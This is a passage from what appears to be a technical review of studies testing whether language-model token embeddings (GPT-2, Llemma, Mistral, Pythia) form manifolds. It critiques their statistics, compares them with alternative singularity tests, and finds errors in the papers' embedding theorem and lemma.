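Choosing the ranges of radii by eye adds an error that correcting for the number of tokens can't remove. In the 2024 study, Robinson and colleagues adjusted the starting point of their band "to avoid contamination from points of different strata". That is sensible when estimating a dimension, but a test of whether strata exist can't depend on a prior idea of where they are. If someone tries five ranges and reports the most striking result, the false rejection rate can be up to five times the stated one.

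The assumed reach is a harder problem, because the true reach is unknown and very sensitive to small features. A straight line has infinite reach, but a ripple 0.001 high that repeats every 0.1 units reduces it to about 0.25. No sample with gaps wider than the ripple could reveal it. The 2025 paper cites a 2021 conference paper on the instability of reach that Robinson co-wrote with Michael Rawson.

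In high dimensions there may be no neighbours within the reach. If we spread 50,257 points evenly over a sphere in 768-dimensional space, we calculate that a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 1.3 radii away, while the reach is one radius. The hundredth neighbour is within the reach only if the sphere is in a space of about 30 dimensions or fewer. The condition on the conference poster is that the tested radius must be smaller than the reach. GPT-2's vocabulary is too small to meet this condition on a sphere of the dimension that many of its tokens appear to have. Flatter shapes, such as a sheet with edges, can meet it. So for GPT-2's high-dimensional tokens, a rejection is mostly evidence against a nearly flat neighbourhood, and few people would have expected one that flat.

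Sparse neighbourhoods also limit which changes the test can detect. With windows of 25 estimates of the slope of log radius against log count, the average slope would have to change at least fivefold to reach an uncorrected p-value of 0.00000002. With windows of 100, a change of about twofold would be enough. These calculations are rough, but they offer another way to tell whether the p-values in the tables are corrected. If they are, the curves of the flagged tokens should have very large bends, easy to see on a plot, so moderate bends would suggest that the values are uncorrected.

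The main limitation that Robinson and colleagues state is that a pass is uninformative, because it means only that the test failed to reject. The doubts about density, reach and dependence concern tokens that fail, and those doubts would remain even if every test had enough neighbours.

### A calibration that would settle most of this

Running the procedure on artificial vocabularies that are smooth by construction could replace most of these calculations. The results would be informative about GPT-2 only if the artificial vocabularies had the same number of tokens and dimensions as the real embeddings, and similar slopes and density.

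One suitable model is a mixture of Gaussian clouds fitted to the embedding table, with enough components, perhaps a few dozen, to reproduce the main clusters. Such a mixture has a smooth density on flat space, even if the density is uneven, so any rejection of the manifold hypothesis on points drawn from it is false. The number and width of the components should be adjusted until the quartiles of the slopes match GPT-2's at both smaller and larger radii. If no mixture with broad components came close, that would be more convincing evidence of finer structure than a list of p-values.

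A second set of vocabularies should have even density but known curvature and edges, such as spheres and slabs of 10, 50 and 400 dimensions. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* has published code for testing geometric estimators on such controlled data. Comparing results from this set with those from the mixtures would separate the effect of density from errors in the t-test. A third set should contain real singularities, such as a 16-dimensional piece joined to a 400-dimensional one, because a test that flags nothing in smooth data is useful only if it can detect a joint of that size.

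Whoever chooses the ranges of radii should not know which curves come from GPT-2 and which from a simulation, and should follow the same steps for both. The window length and the correction must also be the same for both, and the program should save the p-values before and after the correction.

One run is enough to tell a false rejection rate of 0.001 from one of 0.02, because the first should produce about 50 flags and the second about 1,000. Checking the smallest p-values takes many more runs. An accurate test would produce an uncorrected value below 0.00000002 only about once in a thousand runs of this size, so two or three such values in a hundred runs would show that the t-test isn't accurate enough for the correction. A hundred runs would take about 50 days on the original desktop machine, but the distances require only about 4 trillion arithmetic operations per run, which a current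 graphics card can do in a few seconds.

If smooth mixtures matched to GPT-2 regularly produced 60 or 70 flags, mostly from falling slopes, GPT-2's list of 68 would need no special explanation. If they produced only one or two, density and dependence could not explain the list, and "Xan", "chemist" and the others would be worth examining individually.

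## Other tests and independent measurements

A change in the slope of a volume–radius curve is only one possible sign of a singularity. Fefferman and colleagues instead look for a single manifold that fits all the data. In *HADES*, Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda (2023) check whether a point's neighbours fill a flat disk evenly. In *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales*, von Rohrscheidt and Rieck (2022) look for holes in rings around a point and combine the results into a score called Euclidicity. None of these researchers applied their method to a language model.

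| Method | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Guarantee | Practical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold and fiber bundle tests | The slope around a token is constant, or never rises | t-test on neighbouring windows of slopes | Error rate holds only if the p-values are accurate | Handles a whole vocabulary in hours, but density can imitate a singularity |
| Fitting a manifold | A manifold of given dimension, volume and reach fits the data | Mean squared distance to the manifold | Correct with a chosen probability, for any density | Nobody can run it |
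| HADES | Neighbours fill a flat disk evenly | Distance between two distributions, with a p-value | Finds crossings of two manifolds of equal dimension, given enough data | Takes seconds for thousands of points, but density and edges count as irregular |
| Euclidicity | None, since it is a score | Difference in holes from a flat sample | Tends to zero on a smooth manifold as data increase | Low dimensions only |

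### Fitting a whole manifold

Tests based on neighbour counts can misclassify a change in density as a singularity. The test by Fefferman and colleagues avoids this error because its guarantee holds for any probability distribution inside a ball of radius 1, however uneven. But it averages over all the data, so 68 badly placed tokens among GPT-2's 50,257 would barely change the result, and the test would not identify them.

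The missing constants are not the only obstacle to running it. The number of data points it needs is of the order of

$$n=\frac{N\ln^4(N/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad N=V\left(\frac{1}{\tau^d}+\frac{1}{(\varepsilon\tau)^{d/2}}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a wrong answer. A sphere of radius 1/2 has reach 1/2 and area $\pi$. If we tolerate a mean squared distance of 0.01 and set every unknown constant to 1, the formula gives about 96 billion points. The bound on the number of arithmetic operations is then a number with more than 300 billion digits. These are worst-case bounds for a two-dimensional surface, and GPT-2 has far fewer tokens and probably far more dimensions. Later work on fitting manifolds to noisy data reduced the cost from double-exponential to single-exponential, according to *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*.

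Two successors change the class of shapes being tested. *Testing the variety hypothesis* (2025) replaces manifolds with real algebraic varieties, the solution sets of polynomial equations, and fixes their dimension and maximum degree. A variety can have singular points, such as the point where the two lines described by $xy=0$ cross. A rejection would therefore mean that no variety within those limits, smooth or singular, fits the data. *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (2026) continues this work with a procedure that either certifies a fitting manifold within relaxed limits or reports that the chosen class contains none.

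### Comparing neighbours with a flat disk

HADES examines one point at a time. It collects the neighbours within a radius $r$ and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which they vary most. It keeps enough directions to explain a set share of the variance, by default between 70 and 90 per cent, and takes their number as the dimension. After projecting the neighbours onto those directions, it measures how far they are from an even spread over the disk:

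$$\Delta^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x_i,U)+\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(U,U').$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the projected neighbours, $U$ and $U'$ are independent random points of the disk, and $\kappa$ is a function that measures similarity. The p-value is the probability that a uniform sample from the disk gives a $\Delta$ at least as large as the observed one. HADES estimates it by simulation and extrapolates to very small p-values by assuming exponential decay. A correction for testing 50,257 tokens would rely heavily on that extrapolation.

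HADES can detect singularities that neighbour counting misses, such as two sheets of equal dimension crossing at "mole". The disk there has to span both sheets, so the neighbours leave most of it empty. Lim and colleagues proved that, with enough evenly spread data, HADES gives high scores near such a crossing and low scores well away from it. The polysemy explanation describes this kind of crossing, so HADES would test that explanation more directly than the 2025 tests do.

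HADES also has a stricter null hypothesis than the fiber bundle test. It treats an edge as singular, whereas the fiber bundle test is meant to allow edges, and it counts uneven density inside the ball against a point. HADES is fast and accurate on suitable data. It took five seconds to find the two circles where a Klein bottle meets a sphere in a dataset of 6,040 shapes of the molecule cyclo-octane, recorded as points in 24 dimensions.

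Lim and colleagues also combine the individual p-values into one test of the whole dataset. On a manifold, about a share $q$ of the p-values should fall below any threshold $q$. They divide the observed share by $q$ and take the largest ratio over several thresholds. On artificial data, this test separated manifolds from singular spaces perfectly once each sample had 8,000 points. The same calculation applies to the 2025 p-values for all four language models if those p-values are uncorrected. The ratio is about 1.2 at a threshold of 0.001 and about 11 at 0.00001, so the result would depend on the smallest threshold included.

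### Holes in a ring

For each point, von Rohrscheidt and Rieck select the data between an inner and an outer radius. These data form a ring with one hole on a surface, and a thick shell around a hole of dimension $d-1$ on a $d$-dimensional manifold. They link points at gradually increasing distances and record when holes appear and close, a technique called persistent homology. They then repeat this with random points from a flat ring of the same estimated dimension. Their score, Euclidicity, is the average difference between the two records over many pairs of radii. The method gives no p-value, so the user has to decide how high a score indicates a singularity.

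In their experiments, the point where two spheres are glued together stood out clearly in dimensions 2, 3 and 4. But they used 20,000 points in dimension 2 and ten times as many for each further dimension, so dimension 3 already took more points than GPT-2 has tokens. The number of neighbours is a more basic limit. Linking points can produce a hole of dimension $d-1$ only if there are at least $2d$ points. Their usual setting of 50 neighbours therefore can't go beyond dimension 25, and GPT-2's median dimension of 389 at smaller radii would require at least 778 neighbours.

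### A worked contrast: a line meeting a sphere

Suppose a thin stick stands on a sphere of radius 1, with points spaced 0.01 apart on both. The sphere then has 10,000 points per unit of area, and the stick has 100 per unit of length. A ball of radius $r$ around the joint contains about

$$10{,}000\,\pi r^2+100\,r$$

points. The slope is 1.84 when the ball holds 10 points and 1.98 when it holds 1,000. An estimate from 100 neighbours has a standard error of about 0.2, so both neighbour-counting tests would almost certainly pass the joint. They have a better chance of rejecting at a point on the stick. From a point 0.1 above the sphere, the slope is 1 until the ball touches the sphere. It then jumps to about 29, and is back down to 2.6 at radius 0.2.

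HADES would probably fail to flag the joint too. Within a radius of 0.1, the joint has 314 neighbours on the sphere and 10 on the stick. The stick accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance, so PCA keeps only the two directions along the sphere and projects the stick onto the centre of the disk. Ten extra points there are hard to detect among 314. The theorem does not apply because it requires both pieces to have the same dimension. *Peel neighborhoods* (2026) introduces another singularity score and compares it with HADES on several shapes, including a sphere that meets an interval. The new score matched or outperformed HADES, and was clearly better near the intersection when both pieces had the same spacing between points.

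Euclidicity should rise slightly at the joint. It compares only loops here, because the estimated dimension is 2. The stick adds no loop, but its points stand above the centre of the ring and help close the ring's hole early. In a dense sample, the hole closes at a linking distance of about 1.41 times the inner radius, instead of 1.73 times. Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck tried a similar shape, a circle glued to a sphere, and found that the estimated dimension averaged 1.12 on the circle and 1.95 on the sphere. The estimates varied more on the circle, which they attribute to points near the joint.

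If the stick had ten times as many points, the slope at the joint would rise from 1.2 to 1.84 over the same range of counts, and HADES would find nearly a quarter of the neighbours off the sphere. So all these methods depend on how densely each piece is sampled, which for token embeddings is a result of training.

Some of the quantities behind the tests are hard to estimate even on simple shapes. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* compared two estimators of scalar curvature on spheres of two to four dimensions, a hyperboloid and a torus. One used only the points, and the other also used the grid on which they lay, which token embeddings don't have. The grid-based estimator was substantially more accurate, even when the point-based one used its best radius at every point.

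Reach is even harder to estimate. When curvature determines the reach, the known error bound shrinks only as $n^{-2/(3d-1)}$. Halving the bound requires about six times as many points in two dimensions and about 23,000 times as many in ten. The benchmark stops at four or five dimensions and does not cover dimension estimators or singularity tests, so it can't be used to check whether an estimate of 389 dimensions is accurate.

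### Dimensions measured by others

Lee and colleagues took each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of their variance. In GPT2-medium, a larger version of GPT-2, the counts in their examples range from 508 for "56" to 635 for the fragment "oit". Numbers have the lowest counts and word fragments tend to have the highest, as in the 2025 results. Because the method and the model were both different, the agreement is good evidence that the order is not an artefact of neighbour counting. They also found that the dimensions of the same 500 tokens often correlate between models of the same family, particularly within GPT-2 and Llama 3.

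Lee and colleagues' method gave a score of 611 to points from a Gaussian cloud, which fills every available direction. That is within the range of scores for real tokens, so a score of 588 for "2018" is little evidence of a low dimension. This result undermines their conclusion that the embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. They acknowledge that the relative values matter more than the absolute ones.

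Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, used only the five nearest neighbours. Their estimate for a token $x$ is

$$\left[\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\ln\frac{d_5(x)}{d_i(x)}\right]^{-1},$$

where $d_i(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour. They combined the estimates for all tokens with a harmonic mean, which gives low values more weight. Three older sets of word vectors with 300 coordinates scored between 13 and 25. For the Pythia models, the estimate rose from 25 at 410 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion.

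They see this as support for the manifold hypothesis, but the estimator assumes a manifold, so its output can't show that the assumption is true. It also underestimates high dimensions, giving only 130 for a 300-dimensional Gaussian cloud. For Pythia-6.9B, which Robinson and colleagues also tested, it gives a dimension of 78, between their medians of 108 at smaller radii and 5 at larger radii.

### Short embeddings near the origin

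Much of this apparent dimension may come from a few unusually short embeddings. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, gives a geometric explanation. In high dimensions, two ordinary embeddings of length $\rho$ that point in unrelated directions are about $1.41\rho$ apart, but an embedding close to the origin is only about $\rho$ from each of them. The nearest neighbours of most tokens are therefore the same short embeddings, all at almost the same distance, and nearly equal distances produce a high dimension estimate.

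Quemy reproduced the Pythia estimates, then removed the shortest tenth of the embeddings and measured again:

| Model | Coordinates per token | Estimate by Kataiwa and colleagues | Estimate after Quemy's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 27 | 10 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 25 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 32 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 34 | 10 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 78 | 15 |
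| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 122 | 17 |

Most of the growth with model size disappeared. In the four smaller models, the estimates rose slightly when a random tenth of the embeddings was removed instead. For Pythia-160M, putting back a random quarter of the removed embeddings restored nearly the whole effect. Scaling every embedding to the same length, without removing any, gave similarly low estimates. This is strong evidence that the high Pythia estimates came from differences in embedding length.

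Quemy also came closest to replicating the 2025 tests, by running their released code on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. The median dimension at smaller radii was 507, which Quemy attributes to a different sample and the code's default window. Removing the shortest embeddings lowered this median to 41 and reduced the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 from 82 per cent to zero. At larger radii, the median rose only from 46 to 57.

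GPT-2 fits this explanation poorly because none of its embeddings is shorter than half the median length, and removing the shortest tenth lowered the estimate for the whole vocabulary only from 15 to 13. Quemy uses GPT-2 as a negative control in that part of the analysis. Running the released test after removing a random tenth of the embeddings would show how much of the fall from 507 to 41 is due to short embeddings.

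Even so, the result weakens one of Robinson and colleagues' two arguments against a manifold, the wide spread of dimensions across each vocabulary. It weakens their other argument, the rejections at individual tokens, much less. The test rejected at 3 of the 4,000 tokens before the removal and at 2 afterwards. Quemy describes the remaining tokens as genuinely rejected, but the count is too small to support this. At the original rate, about five rejections would be expected in 4,000 tokens, and chance alone would give four if the p-values are uncorrected. Checking whether the three tokens are on the original list of 68 would be more informative.

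A cluster of short embeddings could also explain why most of the 2025 rejections involve falling slopes. When a ball around an ordinary token reaches the cluster, the count of tokens inside it rises very steeply and then levels off. If this were the main cause, removing the cluster should remove most of the rejections, but a drop from three rejections to two is too small to confirm this or rule it out. Running the test on all 50,257 tokens with every embedding scaled to the same length would be a better check.

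### Papers that build on the rejections

The most direct comparison between neighbour counting and HADES on learned token embeddings comes from a game-playing model. Curry and Speranzon report preliminary experiments in which a variant of the counting method agrees with HADES and another technique on the model's 256-dimensional tokens. The agreement is encouraging for the method, but these tokens represent images of a game, so it does not confirm any rejection in GPT-2.

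*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* accepts the 2025 finding, but its formal hypothesis is still that all token embeddings lie on one smooth, compact, connected manifold. The finding and the hypothesis are compatible only because the hypothesis sets no minimum reach for the manifold. For the same reason, no test on the embeddings could refute the hypothesis.

Zhao's *TokenBlowUp* (2025) assumes the singularities exist and proposes a way to remove them. Its central tool is the blow-up, an operation from algebraic geometry that replaces a point with the set of all lines through it. A token such as "mole" would then have a space of directions instead of one vector, and a learned function would use the surrounding text to select the direction for the intended meaning. Zhao states a theorem and outlines an architecture, but offers no new test of whether flagged tokens are singular.

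*TokenBlowUp* defines a singular token much more loosely than a statistical test would. The definition includes any token whose local dimension differs by more than a chosen amount between two radii, with no allowance for chance. Even a point in the middle of a narrow strip of paper, where the surface is smooth, could qualify. The algebra does not establish a singularity either, because the blow-up acts on the surrounding space of all possible vectors, which is smooth at every token. Zhao therefore has to postulate that a change in the neighbour count reflects an algebraic defect. Zhao withdrew the paper on 30 October 2025.

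## The argument that singularities reach the model's output

A singularity in the token subspace would matter little if the model's layers smoothed it out before producing an answer. Robinson and colleagues argue that the layers usually don't. They rely on Theorem 2, which concerns whether a transformer (the type of network behind all four models) preserves the shape of the space of prompts, and on a lemma from which they conclude that longer prompts cannot remove singularities. Both contain mistakes. Much of the argument holds once these are corrected, but it doesn't support the further claim that flagged tokens make outputs unstable.

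### Theorem 2

The theorem starts from a bounding manifold $Z$, a smooth space of dimension $d$ that contains the whole token subspace $T$. Let $w$ be the length of the context window, the number of tokens the model can read at once, and suppose that a prompt fills it. The possible prompts then form the space $T^w$, whose points are sequences of $w$ points of $T$. Each token embedding has $\ell$ coordinates. If someone collects $m$ output tokens, with

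$$m>\frac{2wd}{\ell}\qquad\text{and}\qquad w\ge m,$$

then by Theorem 2 a generic transformer gives a topological embedding of $T^w$ into the output.

A topological embedding is a continuous map that sends different points to different places and has a continuous inverse. It can stretch or bend a shape, but it can't tear it or glue parts of it together. The joint between a sphere and a stick is therefore still a joint afterwards. A cusp may disappear, since stretching can flatten it, so Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee that the suspected cusp at "ember" in Mistral reaches the model's output.

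The theorem's "output" is a list of vectors, one for each new token, from which the model computes probabilities. A user normally sees only text, which the program produces by drawing tokens at random from those probabilities. The theorem does not apply to the text, because a continuous space can't be embedded in a list of discrete symbols.

The method comes from a related project. Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025) proved a similar theorem in *Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts*, which is about recovering a model's hidden token subspace from its responses. They keep every token of the prompt fixed except the last, which varies over $Z$, and record $q$ numbers about each of $m$ output tokens. If

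$$2d<m\min(q,\ell)\le w\min(q,\ell),$$

then for a generic model and a generic way of measuring, the recorded numbers embed $Z$, provided $Z$ is compact.

The factor of 2 comes from Hassler Whitney's embedding theorem. Two points on $Z$ have $2d$ free coordinates in total. They collide if the model produces the same recorded numbers for both, which imposes $m\min(q,\ell)$ equations. When there are more equations than unknowns, a collision is a coincidence that a tiny change to the model would remove. Theorem 2 has the same inequality with $wd$ in place of $d$, because all $w$ tokens vary, and with $\ell$ numbers per output token.

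Robinson, Dey and Kushner prove their result for "generic" models, meaning those in a residual set, which is the intersection of countably many open and dense sets in the space of all smooth functions. Any smooth function therefore has a well-behaved one arbitrarily close to it. But transformers of a given design have only finitely many adjustable parameters, so they form a very thin family within that space. A property can be generic among smooth functions and still fail for every transformer, just as removing a line from a plane leaves an open and dense set that contains no point of the line.

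### Recovering Llemma's tokens from its responses

Robinson, Dey and Kushner tried their method on Llemma-7B, whose embeddings are public, so they could check the result. They prompted the model with each of its 32,016 tokens, preceded only by the start marker that Llemma requires. In the main version, they collected 30 output tokens and the three highest probabilities at each position, which gave every token 90 new coordinates. This took 13 hours on a laptop.

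Their estimate of $d$ was 29, because the 2024 study had found no piece of Llemma's token subspace with more than 14 dimensions, and a space of dimension $k$ fits in a Euclidean space of dimension $2k+1$. The condition holds because 90 is greater than $2d = 58$. They also tried two versions with a probability for every token in the vocabulary, one averaging over 30 output tokens and one using a single output token. The preprint's proof requires at least three output tokens. The preprint claims that the condition guarantees this, but the single-token version is a counterexample. This error doesn't matter there, because Whitney's theorem covers that case directly.

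On a sample of 200 tokens, half of them chosen for their low dimension, all three versions separated the two halves, though with some bias and more scatter than the original embeddings. Over the full vocabulary, the main version gave dimensions close to those of Llemma's embeddings at larger radii. Llemma's responses therefore carry some information about the rough local dimension of its tokens. Robinson, Dey and Kushner also tried to compare holes in the two spaces, but the computation ran out of memory, so they checked only dimension.

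The experiment gives less support to the claim about singularities. The volume–radius curve for the token "}" computed from the original embeddings has corners, including a nearly vertical stretch at a radius of about 1.2. The curve computed from the responses has a matching slope at larger radii but no corners. Other tokens' curves generally lacked corners too, so each token was given one dimension instead of two. Tokens with almost no neighbours in the original embeddings, where their dimension was below 1, also moved closer to the typical dimension of about 10 in the responses, although an exact embedding would have kept them isolated.

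The manifold test checks for corners, so it would probably find little in the reconstructed space. Robinson, Dey and Kushner suggest that small-scale variation among embeddings is mostly noise and affects responses less. If they are right, the theorem may hold exactly but have no visible consequence, because the singular structure survives only at scales that barely affect the output.

### The arithmetic for four models

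To check the condition in Theorem 2, Robinson and colleagues used each model's median local dimension as $d$:

| Model | $\ell$ | $w$ | $d$, smaller radii | Output tokens needed | $d$, larger radii | Output tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 1,024 | 389 | 1,038 | 14 | 38 |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,193 | 11 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 48 | 97 | 6 | 13 |
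| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 108 | 217 | 5 | 11 |

For GPT-2 at smaller radii, $2\times1{,}024\times389/768$ is about 1,037.3, so $m$ must be at least 1,038, which exceeds the window of 1,024, so the condition fails. For Mistral the same calculation gives exactly 96, so 97 output tokens are enough. At smaller radii Mistral and Pythia pass while GPT-2 and Llemma fail, and at larger radii all four pass.

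The length of the window makes no difference to who passes. A suitable $m$ exists whenever $2wd/\ell$ is less than $w$, since we can then take $m=w$. Dividing by $w$ leaves

$$2d<\ell.$$

GPT-2 fails because 778 is slightly more than 768. It would have passed with a median of 383. Llemma fails because of its figure of 4,096, which probably reflects tied distances rather than a real dimension.

The bounding manifold must contain every token, and it can't contain a piece with more dimensions than its own, so its dimension $d$ must be at least the largest local dimension, not the median. A quarter of GPT-2's tokens have an estimated dimension of at least 531 at smaller radii, so if those estimates are right, $d$ is at least 531. The estimates at larger radii can't be used instead, because they leave out short-range variation that the manifold must also contain. Even the largest local dimension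 may be too small for $d$. Two crossing lines, for example, have dimension 1 everywhere except at the crossing, but no one-dimensional manifold contains them both. The $2k+1$ rule in the Llemma experiment allows for this.

If we apply the $2k+1$ rule to the upper quartile dimensions for Mistral and Pythia, 220 and 235, $2d$ is 882 and 942, well below the limit of 4,096. A few tokens of much higher dimension could still break the condition, because an upper quartile doesn't show how large the highest values are.

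### Tokens that drop out of the window

Theorem 2 also has a problem that better estimates of $d$ would not fix. After each output token, the window drops its oldest token and adds the new one at the end. The first token of a full window therefore directly affects only the first output. If two prompts that fill the window differ only in their first token and give the same first output, every later output is the same too.

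This isn't a problem for the theorem by Robinson, Dey and Kushner, where only the last token varies and stays in the window for all $m$ outputs. In Theorem 2, every token varies. Two prompts that differ only in their first token have $(w+1)d$ free coordinates between them, $d$ for each of the two first tokens and $(w-1)d$ for the tokens they share. A collision imposes only $\ell$ equations. If $(w+1)d$ is at least $\ell$, some models have collisions that no small adjustment can remove.

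In the smallest case, let $T$ be a closed loop in three-dimensional space, with a window of two tokens and two outputs, so that $d=1$, $\ell=3$ and $w=m=2$. The condition holds because 2 is greater than 4/3. If we fix the second token and move the first around the loop, the first output traces a closed curve. Changing the second token moves this curve. Suppose that, as the curve moves, one strand passes through another from front to back. At the moment of contact, two different first tokens give the same first output, and therefore the same second output. A slight change to the model shifts the moment of contact but doesn't prevent it, so every model in some open region fails to embed $T^2$. A generic property must hold for some model in every open region, so the theorem is false as stated.

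Ruling out these collisions would require $\ell>(w+1)d$. GPT-2 does not meet this condition even with $d=1$, since $(w+1)d$ is then 1,025 and $\ell$ is 768. The other three models also miss it with $d=1$, where $(w+1)d$ exceeds $\ell$ by one.

Something close to the theorem should still hold for shorter prompts. If a prompt of $s$ tokens and the response fit in the window together, no token drops out, and the original count of equations and unknowns works again with $s$ in place of $w$. The number of output tokens must then exceed $2sd/\ell$. For a prompt of 100 tokens, GPT-2 would need 102 output tokens even with $d=389$, and Llemma would need 201 even with its inflated $d$ of 4,096. Both responses fit easily in the window with the prompt. This version doesn't require $2d<\ell$, so it mostly removes the distinction Robinson and colleagues draw between models that pass and models that fail.

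### Longer contexts and the dogbone space

Robinson and colleagues argue that putting a singular token in a longer prompt does not reliably remove the singularity. They use the lemma that if $X$ and $X\times Y$ are both manifolds, then so is $Y$. A prompt of $w$ tokens is a prompt of $w-1$ tokens plus one more, so $T^w=T^{w-1}\times T$. If $T$ is not a manifold, the lemma implies that $T^{w-1}$ and $T^w$ can't both be manifolds. Robinson and colleagues conclude that at best every other prompt length is free of singularities.

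The lemma is false. In the 1950s R. H. Bing constructed a counterexample, now called the dogbone space, by shrinking each of infinitely many tangled arcs in three-dimensional space to a point. The dogbone space is not a manifold, but its product with a line is four-dimensional Euclidean space, as *Geometry and quasisymmetric parametrization of Semmes spaces* (2011) confirms. If $X$ is the line and $Y$ is the dogbone space, both conditions of the lemma hold but its conclusion fails. The proof goes wrong where Robinson and colleagues call the projection from $X\times Y$ to $Y$ a submersion. That term applies only to maps between smooth manifolds, so they assume what they set out to prove.

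*Real Analysis, Quantitative Topology, and Geometric Complexity* notes that spaces like Bing's example exist in every dimension from 3 upwards, and that the product of two non-manifolds can be a manifold. The second fact complicates the argument about context, since $T\times T$ is a product of two non-manifolds whenever $T$ is not a manifold.

We don't need the lemma for the singularities that people suspect in token embeddings. Suppose that pieces of different dimensions $a$ and $b$ meet at some token. Take any prompt that contains this token once, and let the neighborhoods of its other tokens have $c$ dimensions in total. Then $T^w$ contains pieces of dimension $a+c$ and $b+c$ arbitrarily close to this prompt. A manifold has only one dimension near any point, so $T^w$ is not a manifold there. In the sphere and stick example, a two-token prompt made of the joint and a point on the sphere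 has pieces of dimension 4 and 3 around it. This argument works for every prompt length, so it proves more than the lemma was supposed to.

The lemma also holds for spaces with pinch points. According to *Survey on the Generalized R. L. Moore Problem* (2012), the product of a space and a Euclidean space can be a manifold only if the original space is a "generalized manifold". Roughly, this means that the surroundings of each point have the same holes and the same number of pieces as in Euclidean space. Removing a pinch point splits its surroundings, so a pinched space doesn't qualify. The lemma therefore fails only for exotic spaces like Bing's, and nobody has suggested that token embeddings form such a space.

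Even the repaired argument concerns only the input. Robinson and colleagues point out in a footnote that $T^w$ consists of tokens embedded one by one, before any layer has combined them. The idea that context makes clear which "mole" is meant is about later layers, which the product argument doesn't cover.

### Different prompts give different vectors anyway

A more recent theorem has no condition on dimension. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved that different prompts almost surely give different final-layer vectors at the last token. They assume that the model is built from the smooth components common in language models, and that training starts from parameters drawn from a continuous distribution and takes finitely many gradient steps.

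For any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues consider the squared distance between the final vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. They construct one set of parameters that separates the two prompts, which rules out the first possibility. Random parameters therefore have no chance of producing a collision, where both prompts have the same final vector, and they show that gradient steps can't lead to one. Since there are only finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once.

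This theorem concerns the parameters of real transformers rather than smooth functions in general, and it requires only one output vector, whereas Theorem 2 requires up to 1,038 from GPT-2. It covers only actual prompts, but a model never receives input from the space between tokens. On a finite set, every one-to-one map is a topological embedding, so for the prompts people can type, the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues already guarantees everything Theorem 2 could. It applies equally to flagged and unflagged tokens, so it gives no reason to single out the flagged ones.

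They found no collisions in practice either. Among roughly 5 billion pairs of prompts, the closest two in Mistral-7B were 0.002 apart after the first layer and 1.274 apart after the last. The closest pair may be a different one at each layer, and the vectors themselves may grow longer, so these distances don't show that the model magnifies differences 600-fold. The guarantee fails if two tokens have exactly the same embedding, which would be worth checking in Llemma because many of its distances are tied.

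### Persistence is not instability

Robinson and colleagues conclude that behaviour near singular tokens "will be highly unstable", but this doesn't follow even if every singularity reaches the output. Instability depends on how far the output moves when the input moves a little. A topological embedding preserves topological structure, but it doesn't limit how much distances change.

Preserving singularities and amplifying differences do not imply each other. The identity map, which returns its input unchanged, preserves every singularity and amplifies nothing. Dividing all coordinates by 1,000 also preserves every singularity, but it makes differences a thousand times smaller. Multiplying a flat sheet by 1,000 magnifies every difference, although the sheet has no singularities.

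A trained model's amplification at a token depends on the derivatives of the function its layers compute. That function is smooth on all of $\mathbb{R}^\ell$, so its derivatives are finite even at singular tokens. The positions of the other tokens determine only which directions lead to a neighbour. Robinson, Dey and Kushner conclude from their theorem that nearby tokens produce similar responses, which is nearly the opposite of instability. The theorem doesn't establish this similarity either, because a continuous function can be arbitrarily steep.

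Robinson and colleagues also predict that repeating the same query near a singularity will clearly produce highly variable outputs. But repeating a query gives the model the same point each time. The responses differ because the program draws tokens at random, so the variation depends on how the model spreads its probabilities. A token at a pinch point will give nearly identical answers if one continuation has a probability of 99 per cent, and a regular token will give varied ones if fifty continuations are equally likely.

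A better argument for expecting some connection is that if "birthmark" and "counterspy" both lie close to "mole", and the model has to treat them very differently, then its function must be steep somewhere around "mole". But this steepness comes from what the model has learned to do with neighbouring tokens, and it would also arise on a smooth, crowded patch of the token subspace. The model can also use the rest of the prompt to tell which meaning of "mole" applies, which requires no steepness at "mole" itself. Measurements are needed to determine whether trained models are steeper around flagged tokens than around others.

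## Evidence on whether flagged tokens make outputs unstable

In their 2025 paper, Robinson and colleagues predict that if two prompts mean the same thing and only one contains a flagged token, the response to that prompt will be less stable. They did not measure any model's responses and left testing the prediction to future work. No later study appears to have tested it, so all the available evidence is indirect.

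The paper doesn't define stability, but Robinson and colleagues describe instability on their poster as large changes in the response after small changes in the prompt. This is a better definition than variation between repeated answers to one prompt. They say only that flagged tokens "may" cause instability.

Even if flagged tokens do make outputs unstable, they are too rare to explain most of the sensitivity to wording that users notice. If every GPT-2 token were equally common, about 13 per cent of 100-token prompts would contain at least one of the model's 68 flagged tokens. The real share is probably lower, because commas and words like "the" make up much of ordinary text and are not flagged. We therefore learn little about flagged tokens from a study showing that models react to rewording, unless it also records which tokens the prompts contained.

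### Rewording and noisy text

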